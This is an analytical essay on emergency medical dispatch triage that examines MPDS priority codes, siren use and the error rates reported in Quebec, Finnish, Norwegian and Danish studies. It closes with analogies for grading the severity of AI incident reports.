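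The seizure code shows how much can depend on the local table. Wales started these calls at Amber 1, and call-takers had to remember to raise them to Red by hand after 20 minutes of seizure activity. In the first half of 2022, the service responded to only 376 of 3,034 such calls within 20 minutes. Clinical guidance had meanwhile cut the threshold for a continuous seizure from 20 minutes to five. The service's clinicians therefore recommended making these calls Red from the start. They also recommended making some serious bleeding calls Red and lowering the priority of the overdose and chest-pain codes to match England more closely.

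Other patients would wait longer as a result. In a simulation of January to May 2022, adopting England's priorities raised the median wait for Amber 1 patients from 85 to 95 minutes. Managers approved the change anyway, and told the committee overseeing ambulance services that it might take extra resources to make up for the delay.

Wales replaced its categories altogether in July and December 2025. According to Welsh Ambulance Service's *Clinical Response Model*, call-takers still begin by asking for the address, whether the patient is breathing and what happened, and enter the answers in the dispatch system. Patients in cardiac arrest, or at high risk of one, get an ambulance as quickly as possible. When there is no apparent immediate threat to life, a paramedic or nurse first reviews the call. Codes of this kind used to select an ambulance, but according to AACE (2026), the association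 of British ambulance chiefs, the MPDS result now places calls in one of three screening groups, and a clinician then assigns the final category.

### Five questions for choosing a response

Clawson and Dernocoeur give local planners five questions to ask about each code. The IAED Journal traces the questions to a 1981 article by Clawson.

Planners first ask whether time will affect the outcome. It does in cardiac arrest, choking, severe injury and some births, and for these the goal is to arrive in under five minutes. Abdominal pain frightens callers and dispatchers, but it is rarely an emergency that a crew can do much about. Most patients with this pain face a long series of tests in hospital.

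They then ask how much time the problem allows, which may be seconds, hours or days. Many patients need prompt help but not the fastest possible response.

Planners should next estimate how much time a crew would save by driving HOT. They should count from the call until the crew reaches the patient, rather than until the vehicle pulls up outside, and consider local traffic, road conditions and speed limits. Over a mile or two, the crew may save only seconds.

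The planners also have to consider how long their own crews take to set off, which can be a bigger delay than the drive. Volunteers may take ten minutes to get to the ambulance station, whereas a crew already parked on a street corner can leave at once.

Finally, Clawson and Dernocoeur ask whether the time saved on the way will be lost at the hospital. They call this the most ignored of their rules. A patient who arrives with sirens on may still wait for a clerk, a nurse, an X-ray and blood tests, unless the condition is so critical that staff are standing ready.

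### What a service gives up by driving without sirens

The textbook shows how little time sirens save with figures from the Tualatin Rural Fire Protection District in Oregon, which introduced MPDS in 1985. Before the change, crews used lights and sirens in all 905 cases. Afterwards, they used them in 406 of 1,057 cases (38%), and the response time rose by 27 seconds, from 4 minutes 31 seconds to 4 minutes 58 seconds.

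That figure mixes HOT and COLD responses. If the times are averages, and if the crews who still used sirens took as long as before, the crews without them took about 44 seconds longer. That is still a short delay, but the evidence for it is weak. The study compares one district before and after a change, with no second district to show whether traffic, staffing or call locations also changed. The table does not include patient outcomes, and it appears in the textbook of the system it supports.

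Later research supports this. *Joint Statement on Lights & Siren Vehicle Operations* (Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues, 2022), written for 14 organisations, cites more than a dozen studies in which sirens saved between 42 seconds and 3.8 minutes on average. Driving with lights and sirens raises the chance of a crash by 50%, yet American crews do it in 74% of responses. Only 6.9% of lights-and-sirens responses to medical calls lead to a potentially lifesaving treatment. Some services have cut their use of sirens to between 20 and 33% of medical calls with no visible harm to patients. Clawson is a co-author and the Academy is one of the 14 organisations, so the statement is not an independent check on the textbook, though the studies it cites cover much more than Tualatin.

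A three-minute delay matters far more to someone in cardiac arrest than to someone with back pain, so the case for driving COLD depends on whether the call-taker can tell such patients apart.

### When a grade changes nothing

With version 11.1, a service could have had a different response for each of the 296 codes. Clawson and Dernocoeur estimated that the average service used about three responses, so most differences between codes had no effect on what it sent. Those differences could still help crews prepare. A crew that receives 12-C-3, for example, knows that the patient having a seizure has a history of heart trouble, and can bring the right equipment. But two grades with the same response are equivalent for deciding who gets help first. Scott and colleagues urge Quebec to consider more than its five types of response, which makes sense only if the ambulance service can respond in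 more than five ways.

The same test applies to any severity scheme for AI incidents. Suppose two hospital reports each involve about ten patients who may die. In one, a nurse reports that a dosing program has just started recommending ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner. The harm could come within hours, but anyone on duty with the right access can switch the program off and warn the wards. In the other, a radiologist reports that a program the hospital stopped using last month had been missing early lung cancers on scans from one make of machine. The hospital needs radiologists and a statistician to find the affected patients, but it has a day or two to bring in the right people.

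A scale based on the number of lives at risk would give both reports the same top grade, and so the same response. A panel of experts within two days would come too late for the patients on blood thinners, and the engineer on duty could do little about the scans. On the dispatch grid, the dosing report would be a Bravo and the scan report a Charlie.

The textbook's last question applies here too, because passing on the dosing report within five minutes achieves very little if it goes to an inbox that nobody at the hospital opens until the next morning.

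## How often does scripted dispatch get the priority wrong?

Even a service that carefully matches its responses to its codes can send the wrong help if the codes are wrong. Researchers have often compared codes with what crews or hospitals found later, but nobody can give a single error rate for scripted dispatch. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) reviewed 18 studies published between 2012 and 2017. Bohm and Kurland rated the evidence as low or very low overall, and the studies differed too much to pool their results.

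Five of the studies concerned cardiac arrest, five stroke and five the overall priority of calls, while the rest covered heart attacks and major injuries. Studies of the same task sometimes measured different things. A study of an Italian service where nurses set priorities from experience counted patients as urgent if they needed a doctor's intervention, and found a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 84%. A study in Perth, Australia, which uses MPDS, counted patients as urgent if paramedics judged them time-critical when leaving the scene, and found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 49%. The nurses may have been better at ruling out patients who weren't urgent, or the specificities may differ only because the studies defined "urgent" differently.

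### What crews found in Quebec

Nicoletta and colleagues analysed 96,099 dispatches in the region around Quebec City from the same five months of 2021, 2022 and 2023. Call-takers there use the MPDS questions and codes, but a provincial committee decides which priority each code gets. P0 is for immediate threats to life, P1 for other high-priority emergencies such as strokes, and P3 for urgent but stable cases. P4 and P7 are for less urgent calls, and P2, P5 and P6 are for transfers between hospitals.

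The researchers judged the dispatch priorities against the crew's decision about how to take the patient to hospital. Crews use sirens for unstable patients, leave promptly but normally drive without sirens for potentially unstable ones, and treat the rest as non-urgent. They counted unstable and potentially unstable patients as urgent, and P0, P1 and P3 as urgent priorities.

| | Crew judged patient urgent | Crew judged patient stable | Total |
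|---|---|---|---|
| P0, P1 or P3 | 18,405 | 57,484 | 75,889 |
| P4 or P7 | 1,082 | 19,128 | 20,210 |
| Total | 19,487 | 76,612 | 96,099 |

Call-takers gave an urgent priority to 18,405 of the 19,487 patients whom crews judged urgent, a sensitivity of 94.5%. They gave a non-urgent priority to 19,128 of the 76,612 whom crews judged non-urgent, a specificity of 25%. Crews agreed with 18,405 of the 75,889 urgent dispatches, a positive predictive value of 24%. Overall, call-takers gave an urgent priority to 79% of patients. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 61.8%, which doesn't match its table.

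An urgent priority was a poor guide to whether a patient was urgent. Crews judged 24% of patients with an urgent priority to be urgent, compared with 20% of all patients. A non-urgent priority was much more informative, because crews judged only 5% of those patients urgent. However, the script gave a non-urgent priority to only a quarter of the patients crews judged non-urgent.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge triage when most patients are stable. Call-takers and crews agreed in 39% of cases, but a service that classified every patient as non-urgent would have agreed with the crews in 80% of cases while missing all 19,487 urgent patients.

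The real share of false alarms may be higher. Nicoletta and colleagues left out 30,971 calls that were cancelled or ended with the patient refusing transport, and many of those patients were presumably not in danger. The researchers also had no hospital diagnoses, so they could not check whether the crews were right.

### The same mistakes, divided by different totals

Nicoletta and colleagues report overtriage of 75.7% and undertriage of 5.4%, but these rates don't match the definitions in their methods. They define overtriage as the share of stable patients who got an urgent priority, which is 57,484 out of 76,612, or 75.0%. They define undertriage as the share of urgent patients who got a non-urgent priority, which is 1,082 out of 19,487, or 5.6%. Dividing the same 57,484 patients by all urgent dispatches gives 75.7%, and dividing the same 1,082 by all non-urgent dispatches gives 5.4%.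 The reported rates are therefore one minus the positive and negative predictive values, respectively.

The slip barely changes the overall rates because call-takers correctly marked about as many patients urgent (18,405) as non-urgent (19,128). When those two numbers are equal, both methods give the same rates. For a single complaint, the rates can differ widely. On the "sick person" protocol, which covers general illness, the 429 urgent patients given a non-urgent priority were 6% of all patients given that priority but 31% of all urgent patients.

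A manager who wants to know whether non-urgent patients can safely wait needs the 6%, but someone who is seriously ill would care more about the 31%, which is the chance that the service will miss how ill they are.

Overdoses and poisonings show the opposite pattern. Call-takers gave a non-urgent priority to only two of 647 urgent patients, or 0.3%, which is among the best results in the study by Nicoletta and colleagues. The study still lists these complaints among those with the highest undertriage, at 11%, because only 18 of the 2,126 overdose patients got a non-urgent priority, and two of those 18 were urgent.

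The choice of denominator is a common problem in research on triage. In *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation*, a Swedish study of when hospitals should call out a full trauma team, 50 severely injured patients did not get one under the old criteria. Undertriage was 4.8% as a share of everyone who didn't get a full team, and 53.8% as a share of the severely injured.

Researchers sometimes have a practical reason for their choice of denominator. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* describes a Norwegian hospital that treats about 3,400 people a year who have only minor injuries. Hardly anyone would consider calling a trauma team for them, and it is hard to say exactly who belongs in the group. Counting each of them as a correct decision not to call the team would make almost any rule look precise, so the researchers divided the false alarms by the number of times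 the team was called.

Comparisons between countries can mislead in the same way. Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues examined 6,416 dispatches around Tampere, Finland, in August 2021 (*Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, 2023). Finnish dispatchers use a national script, and software generates the code from the answers. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 71%.

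Nurses and paramedics at Oslo's dispatch centre set priorities using a national guideline rather than MPDS. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* (Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues, 2025) compared those priorities with injury scores from the national trauma registry. Of 1,028 patients with severe injuries, 872 got the highest priority, so sensitivity was 85%, as in Finland. But 1,441 of 1,616 patients with minor injuries also got it, so specificity was 11%. The calculation leaves out patients with moderate injuries.

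Nilsbakken and colleagues consider their overtriage rate of 89% in line with the 71% in Finland. However, the Norwegian figure is a share of patients with minor injuries, while the Finnish one is a share of urgent dispatches. The table below gives the rate calculated both ways for all three studies.

| | Quebec | Finland | Oslo, injuries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, % of urgent dispatches | 76 | 71 | 62 |
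| False alarms, % of non-urgent patients | 75 | 30 | 89 |
| Missed patients, % of urgent patients | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Missed patients, % of non-urgent dispatches | 5 | 3 | 47 |

Oslo has the lowest false-alarm rate of the three in the top row and the highest in the row below. Its results are also hard to compare with the others because people with minor injuries mostly enter its registry only if a trauma team met them at the hospital. Someone with a sprained wrist who correctly got a low priority would usually not be included, so the study probably understates specificity for injured callers in general.

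### The reply from the people who maintain MPDS

Scott and colleagues all work for the organisation behind MPDS, so they have an interest in how the Quebec results look, but anyone can check their objections against the numbers.

Their complaint about lumping several levels together as "urgent" is partly right. Crews judged 51% of P0 patients stable, compared with 67.5% at P1 and 85.9% at P3, so the three levels clearly differ. P3 is also meant for patients who are urgent but stable, yet the study counted a false alarm when a call-taker correctly gave a stable patient P3. P3 accounted for 55% of all false alarms. But even when Nicoletta and colleagues left P3 out, 66% of the remaining urgent dispatches were false alarms.

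The objection is weaker for the MPDS levels themselves. Charlie and Delta both call for an advanced crew but differ in how fast it drives. In the American data from Levy and colleagues, however, patients at these two levels were almost equally likely to have a time-critical outcome in hospital.

Scott and colleagues also argue that a patient may have needed a crew even if the crew finds them stable. They compare dispatch to a hospital's front desk, where a triage nurse decides who sees the doctor first but doesn't send everyone else home. Their main example is the chest-pain patient coded 10-C-3, who needs a prompt heart assessment whatever the crew finds.

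This case is a poor example for the study. The criteria that Quebec's crews follow list chest pain in patients over 35 as a reason for prompt transport, which the researchers counted as urgent. If the crew followed the criteria, the study would have counted this patient's urgent dispatch as correct. Crews still judged 70% of the chest-pain patients stable. Presumably many were younger, or the crew decided that they did not have chest pain after all.

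The argument is stronger for other complaints. A decision about how to drive to hospital doesn't measure whether a patient needed an examination. The result can also be tested against a different reference standard. Levy and colleagues looked at treatment instead of transport, and only about one in ten Delta responses involved a treatment they considered time-critical. By that measure too, most high-priority patients did not need help within minutes.

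### How many false alarms to accept for each patient found

A service can reduce its false alarms by counting fewer priorities as urgent, but it will then miss more urgent patients. The table below, calculated from the Quebec figures, shows how both errors change with the cutoff for "urgent".

| Priorities treated as urgent | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| P0 only | 7% | 98% |
| P0 and P1 | 68% | 66% |
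| P0, P1 and P3 | 94% | 25% |
| P0, P1, P3 and P4 | 97% | 14% |

Counting P3 as non-urgent cuts false alarms by more than half, but the service then misses nearly a third of urgent patients instead of one in 18, so no single row is the correct one.

Nicoletta and colleagues scored the standard MPDS levels on the same calls and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 32.6%. The standard levels would have missed about 870 more urgent patients than Quebec's priorities, but raised about 5,800 fewer false alarms. Whether the standard levels are an improvement depends on how much harm a needless urgent response does.

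To compare the two systems without choosing a cutoff, the researchers calculated the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent patient had a higher priority than a randomly chosen stable one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Quebec's priorities scored 0.699 and the standard levels 0.703, so they were almost equally good at telling urgent patients from stable ones, and the difference was mostly that Quebec had chosen to be more cautious.

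In June 2023 the provincial committee became more cautious still, raising the priority of 102 codes and lowering that of 24. Between the 2022 and 2023 study periods, sensitivity rose from 94.4% to 95.5% and specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%. For every 10,000 patients, dispatch would identify about 22 more urgent patients and raise 240 more false alarms, or roughly 11 false alarms for each extra urgent patient identified.

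The revision may not account for all of these changes. Between 2021 and 2022, sensitivity had already risen by the same amount and specificity had fallen by 1.8 points, and there was no comparison region. The abstract reports a 2.5% fall in undertriage and a 3.7% rise in overtriage, but the yearly rates in the paper changed by only 1.2 and 2.2 percentage points from 2021 to 2023. Nurses in Quebec review P4 and P7 calls to see whether the patient could go somewhere other than an emergency department, and about 622 calls no longer qualified for this review because the revision had raised their priority.

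Dispatch has no agreed limit for either kind of error. For trauma care, the American College of Surgeons recommends keeping undertriage below 5% and overtriage between 25 and 35%. Quebec's priorities would miss both targets, though Nilsbakken and colleagues point out that the targets mainly concern hospital trauma teams.

A script for AI incident reports would also need a line of this kind. If only one report in 100 were serious, a script with Quebec's sensitivity and specificity would raise nearly 80 false alarms for each serious report it found, compared with three for each urgent patient in Quebec. Moving the line can't solve that problem, so the receiver would need better questions or a second reviewer like Quebec's nurses.

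### Errors depend on the complaint

For nine types of complaint in Quebec, including chest pain, breathing problems and stroke, every patient got an urgent priority, so sensitivity was 100% and specificity was zero. These complaints made up 40% of the dispatches. For the remaining complaints together, where the answers could make a call urgent or non-urgent, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 38%.

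The table below shows how much results varied between complaints. It gives missed patients as a share of urgent patients, unlike the paper's own table.

| Complaint | Dispatches | False alarms, % of urgent dispatches | Missed patients, % of urgent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 103 | 27 | 0 |
| Allergic reaction | 837 | 47 | 5 |
| Chest pain | 11,183 | 70 | 0 |
| Sick person | 14,322 | 86 | 31 |
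| Falls | 14,380 | 90 | 19 |
| Abdominal pain | 3,967 | 90 | 36 |

The protocols for general illness, falls and abdominal pain accounted for three-quarters of all the missed patients and also produced a great many false alarms. Their questions therefore did a poor job of separating urgent patients from the others, and the problem was not just that they set priorities too high or too low overall. Finnish dispatchers gave an urgent priority to only 12% of patients with abdominal pain, compared with 53% in Quebec. They missed five of the 16 urgent patients, a similar share to Quebec's, but 16 is too few for a firm comparison.

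Falls were a weak point in Oslo too. About half of the severely injured patients who got a low priority had fallen from a low height, and about half were over 66. An older person can be badly hurt by a fall at home without anything in the call sounding dramatic. After adjusting for how the injury happened and how severe it was, Nilsbakken and colleagues found that severely injured older people had nearly twice the odds of a low priority that younger adults had. Women had 81% higher odds than men. Traffic accidents made up half of the false alarms. The researchers suggest that this may be a holdover from a time when such accidents more often caused major injuries.

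Levy and colleagues asked which calls could wait when a service runs out of ambulances. They grouped the codes by protocol and level, and studied the 162 groups that appeared at least 120 times in their data from eight American systems. They classed a group as safe to hold if fewer than 1% of responses involved time-critical treatment by the crew and fewer than 5% of patients had a time-critical outcome in the emergency department, and as unsafe if either figure was above 10%.

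Holding was safe for 30 groups, covering 8% of responses, and unsafe for 72 groups, covering 52%. The rest fell in between. The letters alone would have been a poor guide, because 10 Alpha or Omega groups were unsafe to hold and 11 groups from Bravo to Echo were safe. Allergic reactions were unsafe to hold even at Omega, while abdominal pain was safe at Charlie.

Some of these results are less reliable than they look, because hospital outcomes were available for only 44% of the patients whom crews took to hospital. One Alpha group, for scheduled transfers between hospitals, covers 36,701 responses but counted as unsafe because of 20 patients out of the roughly 150 with hospital data.

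For the 11 higher-level groups that could wait, the printed hospital rates are shares of all responses, but the note under the table calls them shares of patients with hospital data. Bravo calls for abdominal pain had 36 time-critical outcomes in 1,420 responses, or 2.5%, which is under the limit. If hospital data were available for 44% of the patients transported, as in the whole study, the rate among patients with data would be about 6.5%, and these calls would not be safe to hold. A service should recalculate the rates before using the list to decide who waits.

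### When call-takers depart from the script

An error in the code can come from the script or from a call-taker who didn't follow it. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* helps separate the two. It studied 184 patients in England who were in cardiac arrest before the crew arrived and whom the crew took to one hospital. Call-takers had coded 72.8% of them as arrests.

The researchers also listened to the recordings and found that in 79.8% of the arrests, the caller described someone unconscious whose breathing was absent, noisy or ineffective. That description should always lead to an arrest code. If every call-taker had followed the protocol, they might have recognised another 7% of the arrests. They would still have missed one in five, because those callers never described both signs.

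Even the 7% is uncertain, with a confidence interval from minus 1.8 to 15.7 percentage points, so there may have been no gain to make. The researchers also counted signs that callers mentioned at any point, including after the call-taker had chosen a code. In 12 of the 50 missed arrests, the call-taker later gave resuscitation instructions, so they had recognised the arrest, but too late to affect the code. Call-takers were also less likely to recognise an arrest in women, as with severe injuries in Oslo.

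Other studies link missed cardiac arrests to call-takers who skip the questions about breathing, but the evidence is mixed. The review *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* includes a Finnish study in which dispatchers followed the protocol on consciousness and breathing in only 52% of cases, and were no better at recognising arrests when they followed it. In another study, dispatchers were less likely to follow the protocol, and less likely to recognise an arrest, when the caller was a health professional. It's hard to tell from such studies whether leaving the script caused the mistake, because a confusing call could make a dispatcher both abandon the questions and miss the arrest.

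Changing the script can also help. Clawson and colleagues compared British calls before and after MPDS added a question about regular breathing to its seizure protocol, and found that recognition of cardiac arrest improved. Before the change, a call-taker could have asked every question on that protocol and still missed a cardiac arrest.

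## What happens when the caller cannot see what is wrong?

A call-taker can only work with what the caller can report. Some callers are next to the patient but misread what they see. Others describe symptoms that could have many causes, or are calling from a different address.

### Gasping that sounds like breathing

Callers who mistake the gasping of a cardiac arrest for breathing may describe it as sighing, moaning or snorting. Earlier studies found this gasping in as many as 55% of witnessed arrests, according to *A survey of factors associated with the successful recognition of agonal breathing*. The true share is probably higher, because researchers relied only on the callers' descriptions.

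For *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (2015), Alfsen, Møller and colleagues analysed recordings of 21 Copenhagen calls to find out why dispatchers miss arrests. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics working with a guideline. They recognised eight of the arrests and missed 13, but the researchers stopped adding calls once they heard nothing new, so these figures don't show how often dispatchers miss arrests in general.

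When a caller said the patient was breathing, dispatchers dropped the cardiac arrest steps and turned to first aid or the patient's medical history. One dispatcher did ask a caller to check whether an unresponsive man's chest was moving properly. The caller answered "I would think so", and the dispatcher took that as a yes.

Callers' medical training didn't always help. A nursing home staff member described a resident as "fairly unconscious" and said that he breathed occasionally and then stopped. This is close to the textbook description of cardiac arrest, but the dispatcher ended the call without giving compression instructions. Alfsen and colleagues found that dispatchers relaxed with medically trained callers and let them take over the assessment.

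In 12 of the 13 missed arrests, the dispatcher still sent an ambulance with lights and sirens, and in five of those 12 also sent a unit with a physician. The main loss for these patients was the instructions for chest compressions. Emergency physicians resuscitated four of the eight patients whose arrest the dispatcher recognised and one of the 13 whose arrest was missed, but these numbers are tiny. Some of the 13 may also have gone into arrest only after the call ended.

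### Sepsis, which no single question finds

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. *Suspicion and treatment of severe sepsis* (Herlitz, Bång and colleagues, 2012) reports that some studies suggest patients do worse with every hour they wait for antibiotics. The signs include fever or an unusually low temperature, fast breathing and confusion, all of which have many other causes. Herlitz and colleagues searched for research on what dispatchers hear in these calls and how often they suspect sepsis, and found none. Even ambulance crews, who could examine the patient, often missed it. In one study they suspected sepsis in only 21% of the septic patients they took to hospital.

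In *Dispatch and prehospital transport for acute septic patients*, Pedersen, Henriksen and colleagues (2017) used hospital charts from Odense, Denmark, to identify 1,713 patients who arrived with sepsis over one year, then worked out how each had reached the hospital. Severe sepsis here means that at least one organ was failing, and septic shock means that the patient had dangerously low blood pressure as well.

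| | Sepsis | Severe sepsis | Septic shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 621 | 1,071 | 21 |
| Came without an ambulance | 63% | 63% | 48% |
| Came by ordinary ambulance | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| Ambulance plus a physician's unit | 5% | 9% | 19% |

The sickest patients were more likely to get a physician, but most patients with severe sepsis came without an ambulance, and 16% of them died within 30 days. These figures are not an undertriage rate, because the study did not record who had called the emergency number or what priority they got. Many of the patients may never have spoken to a dispatcher.

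*Early Identification of Sepsis by Emergency Medical Services* (2026) followed 597 ambulance patients, 12 of whom turned out to have sepsis. Dispatchers had given six of these patients a medium priority, while hospital staff put eight of the 12 in the most urgent group. Twelve patients are too few to show much, and some may have got worse on the way to hospital.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Danish guideline has entries for fever, headache and breathing difficulties but none for signs specific to sepsis. A dispatcher could therefore put a septic patient in any of several categories, including "unclear problem".

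### Callers who are somewhere else

Patients seldom make the call themselves. *The difficult medical emergency call* (Møller, Kjærulff and colleagues, 2017) cites a Swedish study in which patients made only 7% of the calls. The review *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* reports that call-centre staff find second-hand information hard to trust and need to ask more questions. More questions don't help if the caller can't know the answers. A study of British emergency calls, *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance*, suggests that callers in this position may phrase their uncertainty to avoid losing an urgent response.

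In one call that Alfsen and colleagues analysed, a man rang because his mother, in another part of the country, had told him that her husband had collapsed and wasn't responding. Only the mother could have said whether her husband was breathing, and she wasn't on the line. In such calls, dispatchers gave up on the cardiac arrest steps as soon as they learned that the caller wasn't there. They sent help based on the description alone, in this case a basic ambulance with lights and sirens.

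### What happened to patients with an "unclear problem"

Danish dispatchers can choose "unclear problem" when a call fits none of the other 37 categories in their guideline. They still have to set a priority, from A (possibly life-threatening) to E (advice only). Møller and colleagues studied calls for adults who needed help in the Copenhagen region between December 2011 and November 2013. Dispatchers chose "unclear problem" in 18% of 78,040 first calls. They gave priority A to 19% of these unclear calls, compared with 47% of calls about a specific problem. Most unclear calls (70%) got priority B (urgent but not life-threatening).

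Dispatchers recorded an unclear problem for 21% of patients over 75 and 14% of those aged 18 to 30. The figure was 20% for patients of non-Danish origin and 18% for Danish patients. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an unclear problem were 34% higher for the oldest patients than for the youngest, and 27% higher for patients of non-Danish origin than for Danish patients. Møller and colleagues suggest that older people may find it harder to explain a problem quickly, and that language may be a barrier. However, their records describe the patients, who were often not the callers.

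To compare deaths, the researchers used 97,293 calls with priority A or B and followed each patient until death, the next emergency call or the end of the study. The bottom row of the table below combines their figures for the two priorities.

| | Unclear problem | Specific problem |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with priority A | 3,531 | 40,852 |
| Calls with priority B | 12,947 | 39,963 |
| Deaths per 1,000 person-years, priority A | 226 | 228 |
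| Deaths per 1,000 person-years, priority B | 144 | 97 |
| Deaths per 1,000 person-years, A and B together | 160 | 161 |

At priority A, patients with an unclear problem died at practically the same rate as other patients. At priority B, their death rate was 48% higher. Much of that gap came from differences in age and sex. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and social background, the rate was still 26% higher (rate ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.36).

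This association doesn't show that the code or the priority caused any deaths. Dispatchers sent ambulances with lights and sirens to 6.8% of the unclear calls at priority B and 6.2% of the specific ones, so patients in the unclear calls did not get a slower response than the comparison group. The average follow-up was about eight months, and a faster ambulance is very unlikely to have prevented a death six months after the call.

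Among all the patients who reached hospital, 35% of those with a specific problem had an injury or poisoning, compared with 12% of those with an unclear one. Injuries such as a broken wrist are rarely fatal, so they lower the death rate in the specific group for reasons unrelated to dispatch.

Results from Bergen, Norway, are another reason for caution. *Characteristics and mortality of patients categorised with non-specific symptoms* (Smievoll, Folkedal and colleagues, 2025) found that dispatchers there gave the higher of two priorities to 52% of patients with a "non-specific problem" and 43% of the rest. Within 30 days, 6.9% of the non-specific group had died, compared with 4.8% of the others. The figures are not adjusted for age, and the non-specific group was about four years older on average. But they show that these patients can have a higher death rate even where dispatchers more often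 give them the higher priority.

The Copenhagen figures are still a good reason not to treat "unclear" as "mild". Across priorities A and B, patients with unclear problems died at the same rate as those with specific ones, even though 21% of the unclear calls had priority A, compared with 51% of the specific calls. Age explains some of this, since older patients are more likely to die in the months after any call.

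*Which symptoms pose the highest risk in patients calling for an ambulance?* (Ibsen, Lindskou and colleagues, 2021) found that 3.2% of patients with an unclear problem in northern Denmark died by the next day. This compares with 1.5% for possible stroke and 0.7% for chest pain, two complaints that dispatchers take seriously.

In *Diagnoses and mortality among prehospital emergency patients calling 112 with unclear problems*, the same group (Ibsen, Dam-Huus and colleagues, 2022) found that 40% of the patients taken to hospital by ambulance received only a non-specific diagnosis there, so the problem often really was unclear. Fewer than 10% had a disease of the heart or circulation, but they accounted for 148 of the 554 deaths within 30 days.

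Strokes give the most direct evidence that coding a call as an unclear problem can lead to too low a priority. *Medical dispatchers recognise substantial amount of acute stroke during emergency calls* reports on 897 strokes that Copenhagen dispatchers did not recognise. The dispatchers coded 419 of these as unclear problems and gave the top priority to 35% of that group. They gave the top priority to 69% of the other missed strokes, because they had settled on another serious-sounding problem, such as unconsciousness.

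A missing answer can itself be a warning. *Association between variables measured in the ambulance and in-hospital mortality* reports on 242 ambulance patients who developed sepsis. Of the 17 who could not answer the crew's question about pain, seven later died in hospital. Among those who could answer, fewer than one in ten died, whether they said yes or no. The group of 17 was small, and the crews asked the question at the patient's side, but a form that treated "no answer" as "no pain" would have hidden the patients at greatest risk.

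Giving every unclear call the top priority would be too crude. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) compared the use of lights and sirens in the Swiss canton of Vaud with the severity that crews found. "Undefined problem" accounted for 84% of the undertriaged cases and 38% of the overtriaged ones, according to *The “unclear problem” category* (Otten, Rehbock and colleagues, 2022). Møller and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for sending a fast ambulance to unclear calls, but warn that other patients may then have to wait.

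It is also unclear how many lives this would save. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval* reports a Danish audit of patients who died on the day of the call after dispatchers had not classed them as acute. None of the deaths were judged definitely preventable, and 12% were judged potentially preventable.

### How services find out the rest

Dispatch services have several ways to deal with what a caller can't tell them. The simplest is to ask about something the caller can observe, such as sweating or a change of colour, rather than for a diagnosis. This works only if the caller is beside the patient and the sign is closely tied to the danger. It works fairly well for cardiac arrest if the call-taker keeps asking about breathing, but sepsis has no such sign.

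A caller's phone camera can let dispatchers see the patient. In *Live video from bystanders’ smartphones to medical dispatchers in real emergencies* (Linderoth, Lippert and colleagues, 2021), dispatchers in Copenhagen could ask callers for live video. Video changed their assessment of the patient in 51% of the calls where they used it, and in three-quarters of those cases they judged the patient less ill than before. They changed the response in 27.5% of video calls, compared with 16.3% of earlier calls without video. However, the dispatchers chose when to use video, and the study did not check whether their second assessment was more accurate than the first. Video also depends on the connection. In *The SEE-IT Trial*, a British feasibility study of injuries, it worked in 53 of the 108 incidents assigned to it.

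If nobody can answer the question, the call-taker can record that. MPDS has a code for "unknown status" on about 20 of its protocols. The *Standard Response Matrix for First Responders* from Greenville County EMS, an American service, assigns the code for heart problems to Charlie and all the others to Bravo, both of which are above Alpha, the lowest level.

A few codes also record why the information is missing. Code 30-B-3 is for an injury to an unknown part of the body when the patient is not with the caller, and 32-B-4 is for a caller whose language nobody in the centre understands. Greenville handles the language code as Charlie, one level above a plain unknown problem.

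Such codes are useful only if call-takers choose them when they really don't know, and if the service then sends someone. The full MPDS label is flawed because it reads "unknown status / other codes not applicable", so anyone who studies the records later can't tell whether the caller didn't know the answer or the answer didn't fit the list.

Services can also discourage honest use of these codes. In Copenhagen, where "unclear problem" is supposed to cover only 2 to 5% of cases, managers began raising its overuse at staff meetings in 2015. Unclear cases fell from 12,743 in 2017 to 8,748 in 2019. Otten and colleagues think the meetings probably helped but can't prove it, and they had no data on patient outcomes. Dispatchers who feel pressured to avoid the category might guess a specific one instead, which would improve the statistics without adding any information about the patient.

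The next step is to send a crew quickly to find out what is wrong. The standard Bravo response, a basic crew with lights and sirens, suits a patient whose condition is unknown. The service needs an address, a free crew nearby and a problem that the crew can recognise on arrival, and crews often cannot recognise sepsis. Some services now send every Bravo response without sirens, so their crews take longer to find out what is wrong.

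The call-taker can stay on the line. In several of the Copenhagen calls, dispatchers had dropped the cardiac arrest steps but went back to them when the caller broke in to say the patient was getting worse. This works only if the caller stays near the patient and the call-taker has time. One dispatcher asked a caller to go and look at her husband's face, but the caller said she had to go and hung up.

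Finally, the service can change the grade once it knows more. Call-takers can alter an MPDS code by hand if new information comes in during triage, according to *Nine golden codes*, a study of air ambulance dispatch in the East of England. In Copenhagen, crews at the scene can correct the category and the urgency of the trip to hospital, and the hospital gets the corrected version. Crews changed the category in 12.0% of unclear cases and 9.3% of the others. In nearly a third of the unclear cases, dispatchers had sent no vehicle, so no crew could make a correction. Re-grading also requires crews to report what they found, and the service should keep the original code so it can learn from the difference.

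### When someone can go and look at an AI incident

An ambulance service can accept an unknown because someone will usually see the patient soon. For an AI incident, the nearest equivalent to sending a crew is often opening the system's records.

Suppose a mother reports that a chatbot has told her adult son to stop taking his medication. She has seen only one message on his phone. If the company stores conversations and she can give his account name, an employee could read the exchange within minutes, check whether the son seems to be in immediate danger, and then search for other accounts that received the same advice. The company could record the severity as unknown at first and replace that with a grade the same day.

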